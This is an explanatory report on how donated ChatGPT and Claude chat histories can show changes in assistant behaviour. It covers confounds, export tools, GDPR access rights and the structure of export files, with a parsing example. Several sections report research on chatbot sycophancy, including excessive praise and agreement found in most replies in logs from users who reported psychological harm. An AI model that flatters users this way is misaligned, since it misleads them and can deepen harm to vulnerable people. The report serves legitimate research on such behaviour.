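# Donated chatbot histories as evidence of how model behaviour changes over time

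## What data donation is and why researchers want whole chatbot histories

In data donation, people obtain their own records from a company and consent to share them with researchers. Social scientists used this method to study social media before they turned to chatbots. OpenAI lets users download their past ChatGPT conversations, and Anthropic does the same for Claude, so users can give researchers a record of months or years of everyday use.

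Researchers can use a donated history to follow one person's requests, and the replies to them, over time. They can find changes in the replies more easily than they can explain them. A reply from 2026 may differ from one from 2024 because the provider changed the model, but over the same two years the user also gained experience, the product gained features and the assistant stored more notes about the user. The main difficulty in using a donated history as evidence about the model is working out how far it can separate these causes.

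### Terms

A bookkeeper who opened a ChatGPT account in early 2024 makes a data donation if she downloads her records and, after reading a consent form, uploads them to a university study. She uploads the export file, or archive, which is the package of conversations and account data that the provider supplies. Hers might hold 600 chats, her photos of receipts and the ratings she gave to replies.

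A conversation is one chat thread, such as one in which a donor worked through a tax return. A message is a single entry in the thread, from either the user or the model. A turn is a user message together with its reply. Ten questions with ten answers in one thread make one conversation, ten turns and twenty messages. Published studies count in all three units, so their sizes are easy to misjudge.

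Behavioural drift is change over time in how the assistant replies, whatever its cause. In 2024 the bookkeeper got bare answers, but by 2026 most replies open with praise for her question. A model update is a change the provider makes to the model or its instructions, announced or not, as when she opens the app one morning and a newer model answers. User adaptation is change in what a person asks and how they ask it as they gain experience. She began by looking up tax rules and now pastes in whole letters to clients and asks how they read. Accumulated context is the stored memories, custom instructions and past chats that make the same model answer one user differently over time. A saved note that she is nervous about starting her own firm may affect replies to unrelated questions.

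### Why more flattery need not mean a different model

Suppose a researcher counts praise in a set of donated archives and finds twice as much in 2026 as in 2024. The obvious explanation is a change in the model, and models do respond differently to the same request. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave several models identical prompts on personal matters and measured how often the replies gave the user a ready-made judgement or decision. GPT-5.5 did so most often. A user who switched models could therefore get a different kind of answer to the same prompt.

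The bookkeeper's habits could produce the same rise without any switch. Her replies may grow more flattering simply because she now sends draft letters, which leave more room for praise than questions about filing deadlines. Stored memory is a third possible cause. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of the memory entries in donated ChatGPT histories, describes how ChatGPT adds an entry when a chat contains context that appears useful for later conversations. A few entries about her self-doubt might change the tone of the replies.

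An average can also shift because different people are in the data, which is called composition change. Suppose praise occurs in 5% of replies to people who ask coding questions and 30% of replies to people who ask about their lives, and neither rate changes. If the 2024 data come from 90 people in the first group and 10 in the second, all equally active, praise occurs in 7.5% of replies overall. If the 2026 data come from 50 of each, it occurs in 17.5%. The overall rate has more than doubled, although the rate within each group has stayed the same.

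Usage data can mislead when the mix of users changes over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much as individual users did, mostly because newcomers had different habits. Donated archives have the same problem on a smaller scale, since few donors were early adopters. Cheng and colleagues' donated data contains 82 messages from 3 people in its first three-month period and 23,714 messages from 52 people in its last.

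The causes also affect one another. Cheng and colleagues re-analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them or one that did neither. Users of the affirming chatbot more often treated it as an authority on personal questions (5.4% against 4.4% with the neutral version), and their rate rose over the three weeks, while the neutral group showed no significant rise. If that holds outside the experiment, a model update can lead users to adapt, and some changes that seem to come from users began with the provider. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) ran into this problem in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which used donated histories from four countries. The same people expressed themselves more in their later chats, and the researchers could not tell from the data whether people had learned to do this or newer models had encouraged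 it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found markers of sycophancy, meaning excessive praise and agreement, in more than 80% of the assistant's messages. The 391,562 messages in the dataset came from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. The finding shows how common sycophancy can be in such cases, but a high overall rate is not evidence that a model's behaviour changed over time. To measure change, a researcher would need to compare the rate early and late in each log. Conclusions about ordinary users would require a different group of people.

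### What the other sources of evidence can show

The providers hold the largest body of evidence. OpenAI's usage report draws on a base of roughly 700 million weekly users. Anthropic's Clio system uses AI models to group conversations by theme so that no human reviewer has to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) applied it to one million Claude conversations in *Clio*. No donation study will come near these numbers. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the providers sort conversations into categories of their own choosing, infer demographics where they report them, and publish only summary statistics. Without the conversations themselves, researchers cannot count instances of praise to test whether replies became more flattering.

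The obstacle to using provider data is access. Hicke and Tomlinson worked with Microsoft's own records and could follow individuals from what was probably their first conversation. They could not release those records, so they repeated their analysis on a public collection to let others check at least part of it.

That collection was WildChat, which grew out of a website offering free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to share their chats. Anyone can download it and apply a new measure to it. Its users knew from the start that others would read their chats, which may have changed what they typed. It also identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so an office can look like one user and a person who changes networks can look like several. Hicke and Tomlinson also found a lot of automated traffic in it, with the same template sent repeatedly, and left out everything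 from September 2024 onwards to avoid the worst of it. ShareGPT, an older public collection, consists of single conversations that users chose to share through a browser extension. People share what is funny, impressive or alarming, and the collection doesn't link one conversation to another.

Asking people how they use a chatbot is cheaper than collecting their histories, but their memories are often inaccurate. Cheng and colleagues asked each donor, before analysing the donated histories, which roles the assistant played most often, such as making a decision or polishing a text. Only 12 of 52 correctly named the most frequent role.

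Controlled experiments are better at establishing cause. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to gather data on long-term use, notes that experimenters can configure the model and the conversation topics to isolate one behaviour, but lists participant drop-out among the drawbacks. An archive can cover three years, compared with three weeks for the flattery experiment above, but nobody assigned the model that answered or held other conditions constant.

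### InVivoGPT and WildChat compared

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between donated and public data. Its dataset, InVivoGPT, contains ChatGPT histories from 300 donors, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The public dataset WildChat is far bigger, with 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, but nearly 95% of those users have a single conversation and around 99% have fewer than ten.

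A single conversation cannot show change in a person. With one chat from each of a thousand people, every comparison of 2024 with 2026 compares different people, and the averages can move for that reason alone, as in the example of the coders. Two chats from the same person avoid this problem but may cover different topics, as when the bookkeeper asks about tax in one and her sister in the other. Researchers need many chats from each person in each period to find comparable requests or average over the mix of topics.

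Only 837 WildChat users met the InVivoGPT entry criteria. Karnam and colleagues randomly selected 300 of these "power users" and compared them with their own 300 donors. The two groups had similar numbers of conversations, 125,495 in WildChat and 138,231 in InVivoGPT. The donors' conversations were much longer, averaging 6.0 turns against 2.6 for the power users, or about 2,750 turns per person against 1,090. Active time averaged 714 days for the donors and 333 for the power users. It seems to measure the time between first and last use rather than the number of days on which a person chatted.

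Some of the gap in active time arises because donors had about nine more months to accumulate a history: InVivoGPT's records run from December 2022 to January 2026, and WildChat's from March 2023 to July 2025. Scrambled addresses may also split one person's WildChat record into several. Neither explains the difference in turns per conversation, which is therefore stronger evidence that people use their own accounts differently from a public demonstration site. Karnam and colleagues also report that conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average in InVivoGPT and 0.4 hours in WildChat. The InVivoGPT figure has a spread of nearly 200 hours, probably mostly because people reopened a minority of threads days or weeks later.

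### From social media to chatbot archives

Researchers had collected Twitter handles and YouTube watch histories from consenting participants well before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 Boeschoten, Araujo and colleagues published a framework for collecting digital traces through donation while preserving privacy, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite as the reference for the method. In 2023 the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics, in *Beyond Red Teaming*, asked chatbot companies to make donation easy for their users. Public debate at the time focused heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The centre argued that red teaming shows how a system can fail but very little about how people use it. It also warned that people willing to donate may differ from other users in ways that researchers cannot measure directly.

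Students were among the first donors. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed the histories of 36 undergraduates, covering roughly ChatGPT's first year. Researchers at Utrecht University began a study with 15 humanities students in October 2024. De Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam, describes how an assistant sat with the participants while they downloaded and submitted their data, which took each of them 30 to 60 minutes.

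Recruitment through paid online panels made much larger samples possible. Karnam and colleagues gathered their 300 histories between July 2025 and January 2026, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella obtained 1,252 from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan over roughly the same winter. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) uses another panel of 767 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who donated ChatGPT histories in winter 2026. Of these, 425 supplied a history again for a follow-up. Repeat donations let researchers compare two exports of the same account and see whether the record itself has changed, for instance because the user deleted chats.

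| Study | Donors | Amount of data | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammari and colleagues | 36 | 10,536 messages | Dec 2022 – Jan 2024 |
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 | 138,231 conversations | Dec 2022 – Jan 2026 |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 | 202,590 conversations | Dec 2022 – Feb 2026 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 52 (ChatGPT or Claude) | 140,834 messages | Dec 2022 – Aug 2026 |

Some papers use the same donated histories, so there are fewer independent samples than papers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which studies what chat logs reveal about a person's health, uses the same four-country histories as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* uses InVivoGPT. If two papers on the same donors agree, that is weaker confirmation than agreement between papers on different donors.

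The datasets also differ in whether researchers can use them to answer new questions later. To protect privacy, Cheng and colleagues had a language model label each donor's messages, and after the donor looked over the results, the researchers received only the labels. They can trace each label over time for each person, but they cannot return to the text to check, for example, whether the replies became more flattering. A provider's summary statistics have the same limitation.

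Almost all of this work concerns ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues' tool accepted histories from either ChatGPT or Claude, but their overall trends pool all 52 donors without separating the two chatbots. No study based only on donated Claude histories appears to have been published by October 2026, though a small or very recent one could easily have escaped notice. For now, outside researchers who want to know how Claude's replies to the same users have changed over several years would have to collect the histories themselves.

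## How a user obtains the archive through export tools and legal access rights

To donate a chatbot history, people first have to get it from the provider. ChatGPT and Claude both have an export button in their settings, and most donors need nothing else. People in the European Union also have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The two routes often produce the same file, but they differ in who can use them, what they cover and what a person can do if something is missing. The main risk for a study of behavioural drift is a file that looks complete but lacks part of the history, because a gap can resemble a change in the user or the assistant.

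### Exporting from ChatGPT's settings

A ChatGPT user signs in, opens Settings, then Data controls, and selects Export. This can be done in a browser or in the phone apps, although the apps send some users to the website. OpenAI sends a link to the file by email, or by text message if the account has only a phone number. The file can take up to seven days to arrive, according to OpenAI's help page *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The link expires after 24 hours and works only while the user is signed in to the account that made the request.

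A user who requests a ChatGPT export on a Monday may receive the download link at any time until the following Monday, and then has one day to use it. If she misses it, she has to make a new request and may wait another week. She can't make a spare request, because ChatGPT accepts only one at a time. Social media platforms allow more time. *Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) reports that on six platforms tested in May 2024, users could download their data for between four and thirty days.

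The download is a ZIP file containing the conversations in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and a page called index.html that displays them in a browser. The page runs on the donor's computer and uploads nothing, so she can search her chats before deciding whether to share them. Older exports had a page called chat.html, which contained the chat history. The new page only displays files from a folder that the user selects, so a donor who uploads index.html by itself probably sends the researchers no conversations.

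### OpenAI's Privacy Portal

OpenAI also accepts data requests through its Privacy Portal, a separate website. The donor selects "Make a Privacy Request", states that she has a consumer account and asks to download her data. She may have to prove that the account is hers, so she needs access to its email inbox or phone number. When the file is ready, OpenAI sends her a notification that includes the download's expiry time.

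The portal is most useful to donors as a fallback. People who can't sign in to ChatGPT can still request their data there, and OpenAI suggests trying it when a ZIP from the settings export won't open. Large files may be especially likely to fail. In *Urgent*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one person described weeks of downloads that broke off after a few hundred megabytes. This is one anecdote, but Hase and colleagues also found that large files often caused uploads to fail in donation studies. If the same happens with chatbot archives, studies will tend to lose the heaviest users, who have the most material for measuring change.

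### Exporting from Claude

Claude users can request an export under Settings and then Privacy in a browser or the desktop program, but not in the phone apps. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* mentions a possible small delay but gives no maximum waiting time. The user must be signed in to use the emailed link, which expires 24 hours after it is created and may work only once. A donor who opens it on a phone out of curiosity could use up the only download. The file contains conversations, account data and any voice recordings the user shared with Anthropic, but not the original files the user uploaded.

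Anthropic changed the terms for its export link in autumn 2026. In late October, according to its help page, the link expired 24 hours after delivery, and the page had no warning that the link might work only once. By late November, the 24 hours ran from the link's creation and the page included the warning. Researchers who write their instructions once and recruit for six months will probably give some donors wrong advice, so they should recheck the help pages regularly and keep dated copies.

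Third-party instructions can also cause problems. Measure Protocol's *Claude Data File Retro*, a guide for members of a research panel, tells them to open "the Claude app" or a browser. A donor who takes "app" to mean the phone app will look for a button that isn't there. The guide also tells donors to select "All" before exporting. Someone who chose a narrower option would presumably get a valid file containing only part of the history.

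### Accounts run by an employer or university

The rules above apply to personal accounts. When an organisation runs the account, the donor often needs its permission to export. ChatGPT and Claude treat these accounts differently.

| Account | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, free or paid | Export button and Privacy Portal | Export button, on the web or desktop |
| University | ChatGPT Edu: off by default, an administrator can allow it | No separate rule in Anthropic's export instructions |
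| Small organisation | ChatGPT Business, formerly Team: no export by members | Team: members can export their own chats if an owner allows it |
| Large organisation | Enterprise: no export by members | Enterprise: members can export their own chats if an owner allows it |

Members of ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces can't export their data either, and OpenAI tells them to ask the workspace owner about access. In the university version, an administrator can allow exports for everyone or only for people with certain roles. According to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*, exports are unavailable to any university that has set up data residency, which fixes the region where OpenAI stores the data. Some students also have to verify their account by email and then start the export again. Before recruiting at a university, a researcher should ask its IT department about export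 permissions and data residency.

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the Primary Owner cannot export their own data separately, only the whole organisation's. A Primary Owner who volunteers for a study could therefore accidentally upload colleagues' conversations. The export also omits anything already deleted under the organisation's retention settings, according to Anthropic's *Export your organization's data*, so a short file does not necessarily mean light use.

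Work accounts can also distort a personal archive. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm buys ChatGPT Business in January 2026. She moves her tax questions to the firm's account, which she can't export, and continues to discuss her sister and her worries in her personal account. Praise might then become more common in the archive she donates, even if neither the model nor her overall habits had changed. Researchers can't identify the cause from the file alone, so they need to ask donors whether and when they started using other accounts.

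Some people lose access to old chats when they merge a personal workspace into an organisation's workspace. OpenAI advises them to download and check an export first, because after the move they may be unable to open an old link or request a new export. Users in the forum discussion complained that nobody had warned them before they upgraded to the Team plan.

### The legal right to a copy

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people two rights that matter for donation. Article 15, the right of access, entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. They can also find out why the company processes the data, who has received it and how long the company expects to keep it. Article 20, the right to data portability, is narrower and covers only personal data that a person has "provided" to the company and that the company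 processes by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. The person can demand this data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format and pass it on to someone else.

A study of model behaviour depends on the assistant's replies, and it is doubtful whether Article 20 of the GDPR covers them. The article applies to personal data that users have "provided", which clearly includes their own messages. In guidance from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include data a company observes as someone uses a service, but not data the company derives from that information. A reply that ChatGPT generates from a user's message seems closer to derived data.

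Article 15 is a better basis for claiming the replies because it applies regardless of who provided the data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that both a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. By analogy, the assistant's comments on the bookkeeper's draft letter are data about her. The analogy is weaker for a reply that explains a general tax rule, but she may still have a claim to it, because the court has also held that a copy must be intelligible, and half of a conversation often isn't. How the courts would treat a full chatbot transcript seems unsettled.

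Under Article 15(4), the copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. The bookkeeper's chats contain her clients' names and finances, which could in principle justify removing some passages. But she typed those details herself, so returning them to her reveals little she didn't know. Trade secrets may also limit what a company has to disclose, but under the GDPR's preamble, such concerns should not lead it to refuse all information.

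Article 12 requires a company to respond without undue delay and within one month. OpenAI's seven days are well within that limit. A company can take two further months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the extension within the first month. If it refuses a request, it must give its reasons and tell the person how to complain, also within the first month. The copy is normally free, and the company can ask for more proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking.

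A similar law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, lets the state's residents request the specific pieces of personal information that a large business has collected about them. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend this by another 45. Residents can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general, but they can sue companies themselves only over certain data breaches. Many other American states have passed access laws, with differing terms.

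### What the right adds to an export button

Karnam and colleagues describe InVivoGPT as a collection made by donors exercising their right of access under the GDPR. But 149 of the 300 donors lived in the United States, and the other 151 in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The GDPR covers companies' activities in the EU and services they offer to people there, so it would not normally give someone using ChatGPT in the United States a right to a copy. The US donors could take part because OpenAI offers its export worldwide. A study can therefore recruit donors in countries without an access law, but those donors depend on a feature the company could restrict or withdraw.

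The right of access helps the European donors when an export is incomplete. Hase and colleagues argue that a self-service download tool must not narrow what a person is entitled to receive. If conversations from spring 2024 are missing from the bookkeeper's file but still appear in her account, OpenAI advises her to contact support with approximate dates. If she lives in Germany, she can also demand the missing data under Article 15. The one-month deadline then applies, and if the company doesn't answer properly, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

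Few studies can wait for a complaint about data access to be resolved. Complaints and rulings help researchers mostly indirectly, by putting pressure on companies to keep their exports complete.

The right of access also covers only data about a person, which limits its use for research on drift. A record of which model answered the bookkeeper on a given day arguably relates to her, so she could ask for it, but the instructions that OpenAI gave the model for all its users probably do not. Even if a company complied fully with every access request, researchers could still lack the information they need to tell whether a model update or something else caused a change in behaviour.

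### How platforms could serve donation studies

Hase and colleagues, who are social scientists and legal scholars, make the most detailed case that companies should do more. They start from three legal requirements: people must be able to obtain and understand their data easily, the company must be open about how it processes the data, and the copy it returns must be complete. To see how companies perform, they collected problems from twelve donation projects run between 2018 and 2024, which used data from services such as Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp.

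The review found fourteen kinds of problem. In all twelve projects, researchers could not tell whether the files were complete, because the companies did not publish what they collected. In two-thirds of the projects, donors could request or download their data only through certain interfaces, typically a browser when they normally used a phone app. Companies also changed their files without notice. Google switched formats in the middle of one study and did not answer when the researchers asked how to deal with the change.

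Hase and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Each platform should have one permanent link for requesting data, and the download should stay available for at least 30 days.
- Platforms should publish documentation of what the files contain, and announce changes at least 30 days ahead.
- The files should include everything the platform holds about the user's activity, with its context.
- Users should be able to authorise researchers to collect the data directly on their behalf.

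The last proposal would help donors most, because they would no longer have to use a download link within a day, but it is also the furthest from current practice. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their first three recommendations are more closely tied to existing legal requirements. The GDPR does not specify how long a download link must last, so a 24-hour link is inconvenient but not clearly unlawful. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers who compiled the list of problems had struggled with these files themselves, most of them worked in Western Europe, and none of the twelve projects involved a chatbot.

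ChatGPT and Claude nevertheless have many of the same problems. Both use download links that expire after a day, and people who use Claude's phone app must switch to a browser or the desktop program to export. OpenAI documents its exports better, with explanations of the files in its export viewer.

### The proposal to limit access requests

At present, a person does not have to give a reason for an access request. In the 2023 case *FT v DW*, the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of medical records even if the patient wanted them for a claim against a dentist. Companies can refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but they have to prove it.

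On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing this as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would add a new ground for refusing a request or charging a fee, which applies where a person "abuses the rights conferred by this regulation" and does so "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as quoted in *GDPR and ePrivacy* by the law firm Arthur Cox. It would also make it easier for companies to show that a request is excessive, because they would need only "reasonable grounds", according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

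A donor who requests her data for a university study has a purpose other than data protection. Whether a company could refuse her depends on how broadly the word "abuses" is read. On a narrow reading, an honest request for research is not an abuse, so the change would not affect her. Arthur Cox notes that the request would still have to be manifestly unfounded or excessive for a company to refuse it. On a broad reading, requesting data for a purpose other than data protection is itself an abuse.

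Both supporters and opponents of the change have read it broadly. BDA (2026), the German employers' confederation, welcomed it as a way to refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, and asked for clearer criteria in the article itself. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that companies could reject requests for not being exclusively about data protection. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law forum, argued that a test of motive is unworkable because a company can't know a person's intent. It gave the example of Uber drivers who used the right collectively to contest unlawful labour practices. Donors do something similar when they pool their files for research.

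The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position. They welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, wanted it to depend on whether the person requesting the data had an abusive intention, not on whether their purpose was data protection.

The member states could not agree on a text in June 2026. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break, your rights are not* reports that a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped it. On 21 October the member states agreed on a version close to what the authorities had asked for. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that under this version a company could treat a request as excessive if it demonstrated "an abusive intention". The example given is a person who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the company.

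That wording would pose little threat to donation. Three hundred donors might send similar requests in the same month, but each would send only one or two, and none would intend harm. A study that asked the same people for a new copy every few weeks would face a greater risk of refusal, although companies can already object to repetitive requests.

None of this was law as of 10 November 2026. The European Parliament had yet to settle its position and would then have to negotiate a final text with the member states. EU leaders hoped to finish by the end of 2027. Reports that "the Digital Omnibus" has passed may refer to a separate part of the package, on AI rules, which the EU adopted in summer 2026.

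If the broad reading became law, the export button would still work, as it does for Americans now, but European donors would lose some of their power to demand data that the export leaves out. They could still use Article 20, since the proposed ground concerns requests under Article 15, but that might get them only their own messages and not the chatbot's replies.

### Where donors get stuck

Researchers should check each file as soon as it arrives, while the donor can still request another. They can also ask donors beforehand roughly when they began using the assistant, how many accounts they have and whether an organisation runs any of them. With those answers, researchers can often tell a failed export from a short history.

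| Problem | How it shows in the upload | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation runs the account and blocks exports | No file, or a sparse one from a second account | Ask about account types before recruiting |
| The link expires | Consent but no file, or a file that ends later than other donors' | Send reminders throughout the waiting period and record the export date |
| The donor exports the wrong account or workspace | A valid file with few chats or an unexpectedly late start | Compare it with the start date the donor gave |
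| Work chats moved to an employer's account | Work topics stop abruptly | Ask for the date and analyse the periods separately |
| The download breaks off | A ZIP that won't open | Retry on a computer, then try the Privacy Portal for ChatGPT |
| The donor uploads only the viewer page | An HTML file without conversations | Ask for the original ZIP |
| A large ChatGPT export has several numbered conversation files and the donor uploads one | Missing chats and gaps in the file numbers | Ask for the original ZIP |
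| A Claude donor exports only part of the history | An abrupt start, perhaps exactly a month or a year before the export | Ask for a new export with "All" selected |
| A Claude donor has only the phone app | No file | Send instructions for the website |
| A Claude Primary Owner exports the organisation's data | Conversations from several people | Delete the file without analysing it |

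## What ChatGPT and Claude export files record

After receiving a working export, a researcher has to turn it into a dated series of prompts and replies. ChatGPT's file keeps every version of an edited prompt or regenerated reply, and a simple conversion to text mixes these versions together. The most useful item for research on drift is the model label, which is stored with a reply and identifies the model that produced it. ChatGPT's export includes these labels, but Claude's apparently doesn't.

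OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages list the contents of an export but don't describe the fields inside the files. Outsiders know the fields mostly from people who opened their own exports and wrote parsers, programs that read the files and pull out the messages. These people describe what they saw on a particular date. Either provider can change its format without notice, and OpenAI did so several times in 2026.

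### The files in a ChatGPT export

ChatGPT exports store conversations in a file called conversations.json or, in larger exports, in several numbered files, according to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*. Marty, who develops ChatKeeper, a program that converts ChatGPT exports into text notes, wrote on OpenAI's forum that the numbered files appeared in about mid-February 2026 (*Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html*).

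| File | Contents | Use in a study of drift |
|---|---|---|
| conversations.json, or conversations-000.json, conversations-001.json and so on | All conversations, with times and model labels | The main evidence |
| message_feedback.json | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Shows where the donor was pleased or annoyed |
| shared_conversations.json | A list of chats the donor shared by public link | Identifies chats the donor showed to others |
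| user_settings.json | Preferences, such as the last model used in each app | Describes the account around the time of export |
| user.json | Email address, phone number, birth year, subscription status | Separates paying from free users, once researchers have removed the contact details |
| export_manifest.json | The path and size of every exported file | Shows whether the upload is complete |
| Images, documents and audio | Files the donor uploaded or ChatGPT made | Explains prompts that refer to a file |

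The table combines two descriptions. *ChatGPT Export Format* is the documentation of an open-source converter. *OpenAI / ChatGPT* describes the structure as of February 2026 and comes from Portable AI Memory, a project developing a common format for chatbot histories. Only the converter's documentation lists the settings file and the manifest. Only Portable AI Memory lists the shared conversations, which also appear in the donated files studied in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. If one of the smaller files is missing from a donation, the donor did not necessarily remove it.

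The location of the files has changed too. According to the instructions for the research organisation Epoch AI's online tool for analysing ChatGPT exports, conversations.json is at the top level of older exports but in a folder called personal/conversations in current ones. The number in a file name can have one or three digits. A parser should therefore search the whole ZIP for any file whose name fits the pattern.

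Images and documents are harder to match to a chat because a message refers to a file by an identifier, but the file's name in the ZIP varies. The converter's documentation describes names that combine the identifier with a readable title. *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats* includes a script, written for a September 2026 export, that looks for the identifier followed by ".dat". Researchers should match files by identifier and expect some to be missing.

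Researchers may not need every file in an export. Karnam and colleagues required donors to share their conversations and made the other files optional. This lets donors reveal less about themselves, but the study has ratings and settings for only some donors, and those who agree to share more may use ChatGPT differently from those who don't.

### How ChatGPT arranges the messages

Each entry in conversations.json is one conversation. It has an identifier, a title, the times the conversation began and last changed, and a default_model_slug field that names its default model. The messages are in the mapping field.

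The mapping is a collection of nodes, each holding at most one message. A node's parent field identifies the node it follows, and its children field lists the nodes that follow it. In a simple chat, each node has at most one child, so the messages form a single line. When a user edits an earlier prompt, ChatGPT keeps the old prompt and adds the new one as a second child of the same parent. Regenerating a reply likewise adds a second reply under the same prompt. The conversation then becomes a tree, and the current_node field marks the end of the branch that was last active.

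The message inside a node has several fields that a parser needs. *Data Models*, part of the same converter's documentation, lists the main ones:

- The author's role is user, assistant, system or tool. A tool message contains the output of something like a web search.
- The content_type field shows what kind of material the message holds, such as plain text, text with images, or program code. The material itself is usually in a list called parts.
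- The create_time field gives the time of the message in Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC.
- The weight field is 1 for a visible message and 0 for a hidden one.
- The metadata field holds further details, including the model label, model_slug.

*Data Models* describes the first node of every conversation as having no parent and no message. In *Supported Formats*, the documentation of another open-source tool, LLM Conversations Viewer, the sample file starts with the user's first prompt, so a parser should accept both structures.

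### An edited prompt and a regenerated reply

Suppose the bookkeeper asks ChatGPT whether she can deduct a laptop. After the reply, she edits her question to mention that she also uses the laptop at home. She finds the new answer vague and regenerates it with a different model. The invented file below shows the result, with identifiers shortened and most fields left out.

```json
{
  "id": "c1",
  "title": "Laptop deduction",
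  "create_time": 1746052200,
  "default_model_slug": "gpt-4o",
  "current_node": "a3",
  "mapping": {
    "root": {"parent": null, "children": ["u1", "u2"], "message": null},
    "u1": {"parent": "root", "children": ["a1"], "message": {
      "author": {"role": "user"}, "create_time": 1746052200,
      "content": {"content_type": "text",
        "parts": ["Can I deduct a laptop?"]}}},
    "a1": {"parent": "u1", "children": [], "message": {
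      "author": {"role": "assistant"}, "create_time": 1746052210,
      "content": {"content_type": "text",
        "parts": ["Great question! Yes."]},
      "metadata": {"model_slug": "gpt-4o"}}},
    "u2": {"parent": "root", "children": ["a2", "a3"], "message": {
      "author": {"role": "user"}, "create_time": 1746052260,
      "content": {"content_type": "text",
        "parts": ["Can I deduct a laptop I also use at home?"]}}},
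    "a2": {"parent": "u2", "children": [], "message": {
      "author": {"role": "assistant"}, "create_time": 1746052270,
      "content": {"content_type": "text",
        "parts": ["Great question! Partly."]},
      "metadata": {"model_slug": "gpt-4o"}}},
    "a3": {"parent": "u2", "children": [], "message": {
      "author": {"role": "assistant"}, "create_time": 1746052330,
      "content": {"content_type": "text",
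        "parts": ["Only the share you use for work."]},
      "metadata": {"model_slug": "o3"}}}
  }
}
```

The root has two children because the bookkeeper edited her first prompt. The original is u1 and the edited version is u2, which has two children because she regenerated the reply. To find what was on her screen when she stopped, a parser starts at current_node, which is a3, and follows the parent links to u2 and then to the root, which has no parent. Reversing this path gives the edited prompt followed by the reply from o3.

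A short Python function does the same for any conversation:

```python
def last_seen_thread(conversation):
    nodes = conversation["mapping"]
    node_id = conversation["current_node"]
    thread = []
    while node_id is not None:
        node = nodes[node_id]
        if node["message"] is not None:
            thread.append(node["message"])
        node_id = node["parent"]
    return thread[::-1]
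```

A parser that lists every message in the mapping finds two prompts and three replies, while the last visible thread has one of each. Two of the three replies open with "Great question!", but the one in the visible thread doesn't. If donors regenerated replies more often in 2026 than in 2024, the parser would count more discarded replies in the later period, and the measured rate of praise could change even if the replies people kept had not changed.

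The same error can occur when current_node is missing, because the script in *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats* then falls back to taking every node and sorting them by time. The script's comments describe this as less precise but useful for avoiding failure when the format changes. The fallback is reasonable for rereading an old chat, but in a study it would mix branches in some conversations and not in others. Researchers should therefore set aside and count the conversations that lack current_node.

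The discarded branches are still worth keeping in a separate table. Replies a2 and a3 answer the same person's prompt a minute apart and have different model labels, so they are easier to compare than replies from different years. But people often regenerate a reply because they disliked it, so the first reply in such a pair will tend to be worse than that model's usual replies.

### Dating a reply and identifying its model

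Each reply has its own create_time, which researchers should use instead of the conversation's times. If a user started a conversation in 2024 and continued it in 2026, dating by conversation would put all its replies in a single year. A script in the forum thread *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* files each conversation under the time of its last update and skips any conversation without one. This works for a personal archive, but in a study of change over time it would assign old replies to later periods.

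To identify the model, researchers should likewise use the label on the message. In the example, the conversation's default is gpt-4o, but o3 wrote the reply in the visible thread. The default can also be empty or "auto", according to *Data Models*. The two fields are easy to confuse because a default can also appear inside a message. In a 2024 sample from the forum thread *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*, one message's metadata contains both model_slug and default_model_slug, each set to gpt-4o. A parser that read default_model_slug by mistake would still identify the model correctly in that sample, but would mislabel replies whenever a user switched models.

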